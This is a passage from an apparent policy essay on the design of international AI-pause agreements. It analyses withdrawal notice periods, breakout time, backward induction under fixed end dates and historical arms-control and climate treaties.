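The delay can be shorter if no one may give notice at first. Under the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, a member could not give notice until three years after the protocol took effect for it, and then had to wait another year to leave (Peacock, Morin and Tremblay-Auger, 2020, *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement signature preferences*). Canada gave notice in 2011. In the opening example, three years without notice followed by a four-year notice period would bind everyone until 2037.

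*Taking Stock of Three Generations of Research on Treaty Exit* (Helfer, 2019) reports the political scientist Barbara Koremenos's finding that notice periods tend to be longer when members are tempted to cheat. Initial waiting periods tend to be longer when a government might later want to abandon its own plan. An AI agreement would face both problems.

### How negotiators have chosen the length

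Finke recommends four months' notice and is unusual in deriving the figure from something physical. The derivation goes like this:

1. A country outside the agreement, previously far behind, acquires enough chips for a training run at the agreed limit and starts to build a data centre for them.
2. The members need to be able to leave in time to stay ahead of it.
3. The limit is assumed to be roughly what one American data centre contributes to a training run for one of today's best models. The shortest planned construction time for a data centre on that scale, which uses about a gigawatt of power, is twelve months, but builders have completed a data centre for frontier AI in about four.
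4. The notice period should therefore be four months.

This makes four months a maximum, which is meant to let members leave quickly enough to respond to an outsider. The condition on open exits sets a minimum, so that the remaining members have time to prepare. If A needed six months to prepare, no notice period would meet both conditions. Even four months might be too long in Finke's scenario. If the members discovered the building site two months after work began and gave notice immediately, they could not resume until two months after the data centre was finished, although the outsider would still need time to train its model.

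Finke acknowledges that construction may get faster, especially if a smaller data centre becomes enough to reach the limit. The derivation also assumes that the members can't reliably predict or prevent an outsider's build-up. With good monitoring of chips around the world, they could accept a longer notice period.

By the standards of other treaties, four months is fairly short. Finke places it at the 28th percentile of the notice periods in the 86 agreements that Koremenos and Nau examined in *Exit, No Exit* (2010). These are the periods in some of the treaties already mentioned and a few others:

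| Agreement | Notice required |
|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | 2 years |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty (1963) | 3 months |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | 3 months |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | 6 months |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | 3 months |
| START (1991) | 6 months |
| New START (2010) | 3 months |
| Paris Agreement on climate change (2015) | 1 year, after a three-year wait |
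| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017) | 1 year |

Article X of the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice to withdraw; Finke's appendix mistakenly gives six. *The Right to Withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)* (Bunn and Timerbaev, 2005) quotes the article.

The NPT's three-month notice period doesn't seem to have come from any calculation. The negotiators took it from the Partial Test Ban Treaty, whose withdrawal clause appears in Hansard (1963), the record of the British Parliament. In *The NPT Withdrawal Clause and its Negotiating History* (2004), Nielsen and Simpson report no notable objection to the period. The negotiators argued much more about what could justify withdrawal and whom a withdrawing state had to notify. Brazil, for example, objected to notifying the UN Security Council.

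Habit also seems to influence notice periods in environmental treaties. Of the 619 treaties whose withdrawal clauses Peacock and colleagues collected, just over a quarter require less than twelve months' notice, about 34% require exactly twelve, about 2% require more, and about 36% specify no period. Twelve months is also the default in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties when a treaty has no withdrawal clause but states may still leave. Countries were more likely to sign a treaty if its notice period resembled those in treaties they had already signed.

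A government used to such treaties would probably find twelve months' notice normal and seven years' very strange, but it wouldn't necessarily refuse. Peacock and colleagues also found that countries were more likely to sign treaties with longer notice periods, perhaps because a long period protects each member from the others' sudden departure. But 2% of 619 is only about a dozen treaties, and none of them asked a government to give up a technology it thought might decide its survival. Helfer's 2019 lecture mentions much longer delays in some investment treaties, which have clauses that protect existing investors for ten to twenty years after a country ends the treaty.

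### Two countries that gave notice

In December 2001, President George W. Bush gave Russia the six months' notice that the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty required, and the United States left the treaty in June 2002. The national missile defence Bush wanted would take years to build, so six months' notice was enough to prevent surprise, but it didn't change which country was better placed to build one. The case resembles the example of the seven-month lead, except that the American lead was not decisive, because Russia still had enough nuclear missiles to overwhelm any defence the United States was likely to build.

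North Korea's exit from the Non-Proliferation Treaty went much less smoothly. According to Bunn and Timerbaev, who both helped negotiate the treaty, international inspectors concluded in 1993 that North Korea had probably separated more plutonium than it had declared. The inspectors asked to visit other sites, but North Korea refused and gave notice of withdrawal, complaining of a military exercise in South Korea and biased inspectors. It offered no inspections during the notice period. China would not support an order to stay in the treaty, so the Security Council only called on North Korea to admit the inspectors. After talks with the United States began, North Korea suspended its notice one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect.

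In 2003, North Korea revived its 1993 notice of withdrawal from the treaty. It argued that 89 days of the notice period had already passed in 1993, so only one remained, and declared itself out the next day. Bunn and Timerbaev think its reasons fell short of what the treaty requires, and many governments still don't recognise the withdrawal. The Security Council took no action to stop it.

The three months did some good in 1993 because they gave diplomats time to bargain. The talks led to a 1994 agreement that restrained North Korea's plutonium production, though it apparently didn't prevent secret uranium enrichment work. In 2003 there was almost no time to bargain. An AI agreement could avoid this by stating that a suspended notice lapses and that any new one must run for the full period.

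Even that rule would leave a loophole. As Helfer notes in the 2019 lecture, the Vienna Convention lets a state revoke its notice at any time before it takes effect. Suppose an agreement requires twelve months' notice, and B gives a new notice on the first day of every month and revokes each one just before it takes effect. After the first year, B always has a notice due to take effect within a month, so it can leave in one month instead of twelve. To prevent this, the agreement would have to allow only one notice at a time and make a state that revokes it wait before giving another.

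The agreement could also pause the notice period while a departing state kept inspectors out. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons has a similar rule for wars: a state that is fighting one when its notice runs out remains bound until the conflict ends. Such a rule wouldn't stop a government that no longer cared about the agreement, but it would make clear that the government was still bound, so the other members could treat renewed training as a breach and respond at once.

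### A delay that changes with breakout time

A notice period that is adequate at signing may not stay adequate. Suppose A has closed its largest training projects and would need twelve months to get ready to resume. The notice must then be longer than 12 − b months to keep B's head start from being decisive:

| B's breakout time | Notice must be longer than |
|---|---|
| 10 months | 2 months |
| 8 months | 4 months |
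| 6 months | 6 months |
| 3 months | 9 months |
| 1 month | 11 months |

Four months' notice is enough only while breakout takes more than eight months. In Gan's model of a pause during which computing power keeps growing, the time a follower needs to overtake the leader falls below eight months early in the second year. Scher and colleagues think that once AI does AI research, it could produce AI far beyond human ability in "months or a few years". That range is too wide to show which row of the table applies.

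The parties could write the formula into the agreement instead of a fixed notice period. Every six months, they would estimate A's and B's readiness and breakout times and set the notice period at s − b plus a safety margin. A country that gave notice would be bound by the period in force on that day, so the margin would have to allow for breakout getting faster before the country left. If s were twelve months and the margin three, the notice period would be five months when breakout took ten months, and twelve months when breakout took three.

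The parties would have to estimate breakout time, as they would with a condition for ending the limits. They could base the estimate on things they can check, such as how many chips each country owns and how much AI speeds up research in permitted projects. A country that hoped to leave would argue that breakout was slow, and its rival would argue that it was fast. If they couldn't agree, the agreement could apply the longer period by default.

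A simpler rule would set the notice period equal to s and ignore breakout time. Inspectors could measure s in drills, by timing how long each country took to bring an idle training cluster back into use. In the example, this rule would require twelve months' notice from the start, even while breakout was slow. Mistakes would still be serious if progress were fast. If the drills underestimated A's preparation by one month, B would gain a month's head start, equal to ten months of ordinary progress if AI were improving ten times as fast as usual.

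A could instead shorten s by keeping its staff together and its chips ready, so that a few months' notice would be enough. But this would also let A break out quickly. If both countries did this, open exits would become safer, but secret breaches would become more dangerous.

Faster progress also worsens the conflict with Finke's scenario. If an outsider can build a data centre in four months, members want a notice period of four months or less. In the table, a period that short is safe only if B's breakout takes more than eight months. If faster progress shortens the breakout below that, no notice period protects members from both the outsider and one another. If outsiders also learn to build faster, the conflict begins sooner.

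### Mistakes that have to wait

A notice period delays dangerous exits, but it also delays fixing bad rules. Suppose members discover a seriously harmful rule once every two years and can't change it until the notice period has passed. With a notice period of three months, a rule known to be harmful is in force an eighth of the time. This rises to half the time with twelve months, and all the time with two years.

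These drawbacks grow with every month of delay, but protection against surprise stops growing once the notice period reaches s. A longer delay still makes leaving slightly less attractive because it postpones the reward. If a decisive advantage is worth 20 today to a state that gives each later year 0.9 times the weight of the one before, it is worth 18 after a one-year delay and about 12 after five. The state may still find that worth leaving for, and with a five-year notice period, members would have to live with each mistake for five years after finding it.

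Different changes could have different delays. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a limit on training lets a dangerous new method through. Members could ban the method at once, because an immediate ban gives nobody a head start. Now suppose the same limit blocks valuable medical research. Raising it for everyone would help whoever was best prepared, so a general increase should wait until all members could get ready. A narrow exception for the medical research could start as soon as inspectors had checked that nobody could use it as cover for a larger training run.

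Many treaties already separate limited exceptions from withdrawal. In *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses* (2016), Koremenos finds that 70% of a sample of international agreements let members withdraw, while 19% have escape clauses, which release a member from particular duties for a time without ending its membership. An AI agreement could allow quick exceptions for medical research but require long notice for withdrawal. Each exception would give members another way to hide banned work, so inspectors would have to be able to monitor every exempt project.

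A delay could also make automatic enforcement less rigid. Manufacturers could build chips that accept a new limit but apply it only after twelve months, instead of chips with a permanent limit. Neither government could then lift the limit on its own chips overnight, and a mistake in the original limit could be corrected a year after its discovery. A year could still be too long in an emergency, for example if doctors facing a new pandemic needed a model larger than the limit allowed. An override that worked within days would help them, but it would also let either government leave the agreement quickly, which the delay is meant to prevent.

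## What a known end date does to behaviour before it arrives

Under a fixed term, both countries know from the day they sign when the commitment will end, whereas a notice period leaves them unsure. The main objection to fixed terms is that knowing the end date changes what countries do long before it arrives.

### Unravelling from the last year

Suppose A and B agree to stop for three years, from 2030 to 2032, and only the threat of ending cooperation holds them to it. Each year they face the original prisoner's dilemma: 3 each if both stop, 2 each if both race, and 4 for racing alone, which leaves the other with 0. To predict what they will do, start at the end:

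1. In 2032, there is no later year in which A could punish B. As in the one-off dilemma, each country does better to race whatever the other does, so both race.
2. In 2031, both know that they will race in 2032 and get 2 each, whatever they do now. If A stops this year, B chooses between 4 + 2 and 3 + 2. If A races, B chooses between 2 + 2 and 0 + 2. Both race again.
3. In 2030, both know that they will race for the next two years. This adds 4 to every payoff and changes no choice, so they race from the first day.

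Each country gets 6 over the three years instead of 9. Game theorists call this reasoning *backward induction*. Magazinnik states the general result in *Repeated Games*, a set of MIT lecture slides. If a game has only one stable outcome when people play it once, that outcome occurs in every round when they play it any known number of times. A thirty-year agreement would therefore unravel as completely as a three-year one.

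People often cooperate more than this. According to *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games* (Benoît and Krishna, 1998), players' actual behaviour fits better with models in which they are unsure about one another or settle for less than the highest payoff. Such players may cooperate for most of the game and stop near the end.

The argument also depends on the game having only one stable outcome, as the prisoner's dilemma does. Benoit and Krishna (1985), in *Finitely Repeated Games*, proved that under weak conditions, a long enough game with a known end can sustain almost any average payoff that leaves each player better off than the worst the others could force on it. The players need at least two stable outcomes that differ in value to each of them, so they can use the better one as a reward and the worse one as a punishment.

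In Magazinnik's example, two players get 8 each by cooperating in the first of two rounds, and either could get 9 by defecting. The second round has two stable outcomes, one worth 5 to each player and the other worth 3. If they choose the better one only after both have cooperated, a cooperator gets 8 + 5 = 13 and a defector gets 9 + 3 = 12. Each player therefore does better by cooperating in the first round, even though both know that the second is the last.

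Something similar could happen to A and B if defection became less dangerous. Suppose that from 2031, racing alone is worth only 2.5, as in the trust dilemma, so stopping together and racing together are both stable. A and B agree to stop in 2031 and 2032 if both stopped in 2030, and to race otherwise. B then gets 3 + 3 + 3 = 9 by stopping throughout and 4 + 2 + 2 = 8 by racing in 2030. Whether the agreement holds during the dangerous period therefore depends partly on what happens afterwards.

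This solution can fail because the punishment hurts both countries. If B races in 2030, A and B would each get 3 by stopping afterwards but only 2 by racing, so both would do better to drop the punishment. If B expects A to see this, the threat no longer deters B. *Renegotiation in Finitely Repeated Games* (Benoit and Krishna, 1993) examines this problem. Like any later punishment, the threat also can't deter a country that expects to win outright in 2030.

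### What a binding term leaves open

Backward induction applies only in years when A and B have a choice. If the chips in every large cluster block banned training jobs until the term ends in January 2033, the race starts then, because neither country can race earlier. Both get 3 in 2032, so there is no final defection to pre-empt in earlier years.

Few commitments would be that secure. If B complies only because of sanctions, and the sanctions lapse with the agreement, a breach in the last month brings B only one month of sanctions. Suppose each month of sanctions lowers B's payoff by 0.5 and an early start raises it by 3. B then gains by breaking the agreement at any time in the last six months. The parties could prevent this by agreeing that penalties for a breach continue for several years after the term. Defectors also need time to win, which helps deter late breaches. In Gan's model,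 a follower that starts cheating too close to the scheduled restart can't overtake the leader before the leader resumes.

Even a perfectly enforced ban on large training runs would let B build data centres and chip factories, train researchers and save up untested ideas. The race then moves from training to preparation, and backward induction applies again. Both countries might prefer that neither prepared, but each would rather be ready when the ban ends.

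If chips lost 30% of their value each year because better ones appeared, a chip bought three years before the end date would have only about a third of its value left by then, so a country would buy most of its chips late. It would start on factories earlier, because they take years to build and stay useful for longer. It could collect research ideas from the first day, since storing them costs almost nothing. The resulting overhang would grow fastest in the final year or two.

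The agreement could also limit preparation, but Finke notes that this would make the agreement harder to enforce. Finke adds that the approaching date would give outside groups a common occasion to lobby governments over renewal.

### What climate agreements suggest about length

Economists have studied a related problem in climate agreements, which usually limit emissions but leave each country to decide how much to invest in clean technology. A country that has invested heavily can cut emissions cheaply, so in the next round of talks the others ask it to cut more. Countries that expect this invest less as the talks approach, which economists call a *hold-up problem*.

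Harstad (2024), in *On International Cooperation*, gives formulas for the effect. Suppose that a unit of clean technology costs 1, that nine tenths of it survives to the next period, and that a country gives the next period 0.9 times the weight of this one. In the middle of a long agreement, buying a unit now saves the country from buying 0.9 units later. That saving is worth 0.81 today, so the unit really costs 0.19. In the last period before new talks, the country expects to share the saving with the others through tougher targets:

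| Number of countries | Real cost of a unit in the middle of the term | Real cost in the last period |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.19 | 0.92 |

With two countries, the real cost roughly triples as the end approaches. An agreement that lasts only one period is always in its last period. *The Dynamics of Climate Agreements* (Harstad, 2016) finds that short-term agreements can leave every country worse off than no agreement, because the lost investment outweighs the benefit of lower emissions.

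A longer term postpones the problem but commits countries to targets that may turn out to be wrong. In Harstad's model, the best term is longer when the hold-up problem is worse and shorter when the climate is more uncertain. If uncertainty is low enough, the best term is infinite. Actual terms have been short. The Kyoto Protocol's first commitment period lasted five years and its second lasted eight, and countries update their pledges under the Paris Agreement every five years.

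Part of this carries over to AI. A country could invest in getting more out of the AI that an agreement allows, for example by adapting small models for hospitals. That would make the limits easier to live with, so its rival could demand stricter ones next time. Such investment might therefore slow down before renegotiation, like investment in clean technology.

The effect probably reverses for chips, because clean technology makes it cheaper to keep restricting emissions, while chips make it more attractive to stop restricting AI. Suppose A and B will race if they can't agree on a new deal, and the race is worth 2.3 to A and 1.7 to B. A new deal is worth 6 in total, 2 more than the race, and they split that gain equally, so A gets 3.3 and B gets 2.7. Now suppose B spends 0.1 on chips before the talks, which would make the race worth 2 to each. The new deal then gives each of them 3, so B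 is 0.2 better off after paying for the chips, even if it never uses them. A has the same incentive to buy more. If both do, the split returns to 3.3 and 2.7, each has wasted 0.1, and a race would be faster if the talks failed.

In Eichner and Kollenbach's (2023) climate model, countries underinvest before a contract ends only in technology that takes a long time to build. They can buy quick technology after the new talks, so they have no reason to adjust early. The same reasoning could matter for inspectors, because it implies that preparation for an AI race should show up first in factories and power plants, and least in anything a country could buy or build within weeks of the end date.

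The length of an agreement can also affect who joins. In a standard model of climate agreements, each member considers the harm its emissions do to the other members, so members of larger groups make deeper, more expensive cuts. A member that leaves saves the cost of its cuts, but the remaining members then cut less. In suitable units, a member of a group of size m pays (m − 1)²/2 for its cuts and would lose m − 1 from the others' weaker cuts if it left. In a group of three, it pays 2 and would lose 2, so it stays. In a group of four, it pays 4.5 and would lose only 3, so it leaves, and agreements in this model therefore never have more than three members.

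*Participation and Duration of Environmental Agreements* (Battaglini and Harstad, 2016) shows that larger groups of countries are possible if members choose the agreement's duration but can't write investment into the contract. If an expected member stays out, the others may sign only a short agreement and hope that country joins the next one. A short agreement discourages investment, which hurts everyone, including the country that stayed out, so a country may join to avoid this. In one version of the model, up to 21 countries can sustain an agreement if they give the next period a weight of 0.9 and the net costs of clean technology and lower energy use rise at the same rate.

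A and B could threaten C in a similar way, by signing for only two years if C refused to join. This might work if C feared a race between the two leaders. If C wanted to build superintelligence itself, it would gain most by staying out of a long agreement that held A and B back while it caught up. Harstad's *Free-riding, Participation, Coalitions* recommends that members set the duration only after they know who has joined. This advice makes sense for AI too, although the investment effect behind it may not apply.

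### Three agreements near their end dates

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited battleships and allowed Japan three tons for every five allowed to Britain and to the United States. A member could end it on 31 December 1936 at the earliest, by giving two years' notice. Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934, two days before the deadline for ending it in 1936. Its designers were already working on the *Yamato* class, ships of about 64,000 tons when the treaty allowed 35,000. Britain ordered two new battleships in 1936 and began building both on 1 January 1937, the day after the treaty expired. The treaty limited ships but not designs or orders, so both countries could prepare while it was in force.

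The end date explains when Japan and Britain acted, but not why Japan wanted to leave the treaty. Japan had invaded Manchuria in 1931 and announced its departure from the League of Nations in 1933, and it was demanding equality with the two larger navies. It might have left the treaty earlier if the terms had allowed it. A later end date might have delayed its exit or led it to cheat.

The 2015 Iran nuclear deal lengthened Iran's breakout time, the time it would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, from two or three months to about a year, but its restrictions had different end dates. A UN arms embargo was to end in 2020 and missile restrictions in 2023. Limits on centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, would loosen from about the eighth year, and a cap on how far Iran could enrich uranium would last until 2031. President Obama acknowledged in 2015 that breakout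 time might have shrunk almost to zero by the thirteenth to fifteenth years.

These dates helped undermine the deal long before most of them arrived. When President Trump withdrew the United States in May 2018, he called the expiry provisions "totally unacceptable", though he also objected to Iran's missiles and its conduct in the region. The end dates don't explain Iran's own breaches, which began in 2019 in response to renewed American sanctions, years before the main limits were due to expire. By 2024, American officials put Iran's breakout time at one or two weeks. Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and the United States bombed three of them later that month.

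A known end date clearly affected behaviour in 2025. Britain, France and Germany had until 18 October to use a special procedure to restore the UN's old sanctions on Iran. They started the thirty-day process on 28 August, after offering to delay it if Iran resumed inspections and talks, and the sanctions returned in late September. If this power had not been about to expire, they could have kept it in reserve while diplomacy continued.

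New START, which limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads each, is an example of a commitment that ends unless its parties act to renew it. The two governments completed its only permitted extension on 3 February 2021, two days before the treaty would have lapsed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, a year after it invaded Ukraine, but said it would keep to the numerical limits. In September 2025 President Putin offered to observe them for another year if the United States did too. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 with no successor.

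The legal limits ended on the set date, but the war in Ukraine better explains the suspension three years earlier. Neither country had much need to prepare in secret, because the treaty didn't cap stored warheads and both could have added some of these to missiles already in service. The Pentagon also concluded in a report that a surprise Russian build-up would have "little to no effect" on America's ability to retaliate. An approaching end date would be much more dangerous if AI gave the first country to restart a decisive advantage.

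### Making the end date less dangerous

Governments could keep the limits in force until they agree to change them. Harstad prefers this to expiry because countries can still respond to new information without losing their incentive to invest. His short Belfer Center article, *Designing Climate Treaties*, points out that trade agreements seldom have expiry dates, but countries often renegotiate them. In the AI bargaining example, extra chips would gain B nothing if the old limits stayed in place when talks failed. The country most comfortable with the limits would have the bargaining power.

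Harstad goes further and suggests making the default limits stricter than countries want, so that they all have a reason to invest and then negotiate looser ones. This could be risky for AI, because a country that disliked the default might cheat instead of negotiating, and one that liked it could refuse every change. The Washington treaty was also set to continue by default after 1936, but one country's objection was enough to end it.

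The parties could also keep the end date uncertain, for example by drawing lots each year, so that nobody could identify a last period from which cooperation would unravel. But Benoît and Krishna show that uncertainty isn't always enough. In their example, the chance that the game continues after each round starts high and falls towards one half. Players get 2 a round if they cooperate and nothing once cooperation has ended. Late in the game, a player can expect about one more round, so a defector loses about 2. If defecting brings in 5, the gain of 3 is larger than the loss, and cooperation fails from the first round onwards, however patient the players are at the start. If defecting brings in 4, cooperation can survive.

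A lottery might also end the agreement too early. With a 20% chance of expiry each year, the agreement has only a 21% chance of lasting through a seven-year danger. A and B could instead bind themselves for seven years and hold the first annual draw at the end of the seventh. Chips bought for that date would sit idle for four years on average, which would make early preparation less attractive. But companies would find it harder to plan, and the governments would need a lottery that neither could rig.

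Relaxing the limits in stages would reduce what a country could gain on any one day. Suppose governments want to allow training runs 64 times as large. If they raise the limit all at once, a country that has secretly stockpiled enough chips can use the whole increase immediately. If they double it every six months, they reach the same level in three years, and the stockpiled chips lose value in the meantime. But inspectors must be able to enforce every intermediate limit, and the Iran deal suggests that several end dates can lead to several disputes. The United States tried and failed to extend the arms embargo in 2020, three years before the missile restrictions lapsed and five before the argument over sanctions.

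Limiting preparation addresses the problem most directly. An agreement could cap how many chips each country owns, restrict how it uses them, and ban new chip factories until the last stage of relaxation. Researchers could still secretly save up methods for the day the limits end. If they had to publish those methods, as under Plan A, the resulting overhang would be shared.

### A term the weaker side might sign

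A government can't benefit from an agreement with no end date if its rival refuses to sign it. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China won't accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States must be ready to threaten "throttling" to get a mutual one. An end date might also help persuade China to sign.

Suppose B thinks it loses 1 unit of value each year it is in second place, and gives each later year 0.9 times the weight of the one before. In present value, it would lose 10 units by staying second forever and about 5.2 by staying second for seven years. If B values protection during the seven most dangerous years at 7 units and expects little benefit afterwards, it would sign a seven-year agreement but reject a permanent one.

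Japan's case supports this only in part. In 1922 it accepted a smaller navy under a treaty it could later leave, but it also won a promise that Britain and the United States would not build new fortifications on many of their Pacific islands. It left as soon as the treaty allowed. B might do the same, since it would have signed partly in the hope of catching up. A would want limits on preparation strict enough to keep B from pulling ahead as soon as the commitment ended, but if they were too strict, B would again expect to stay behind permanently.
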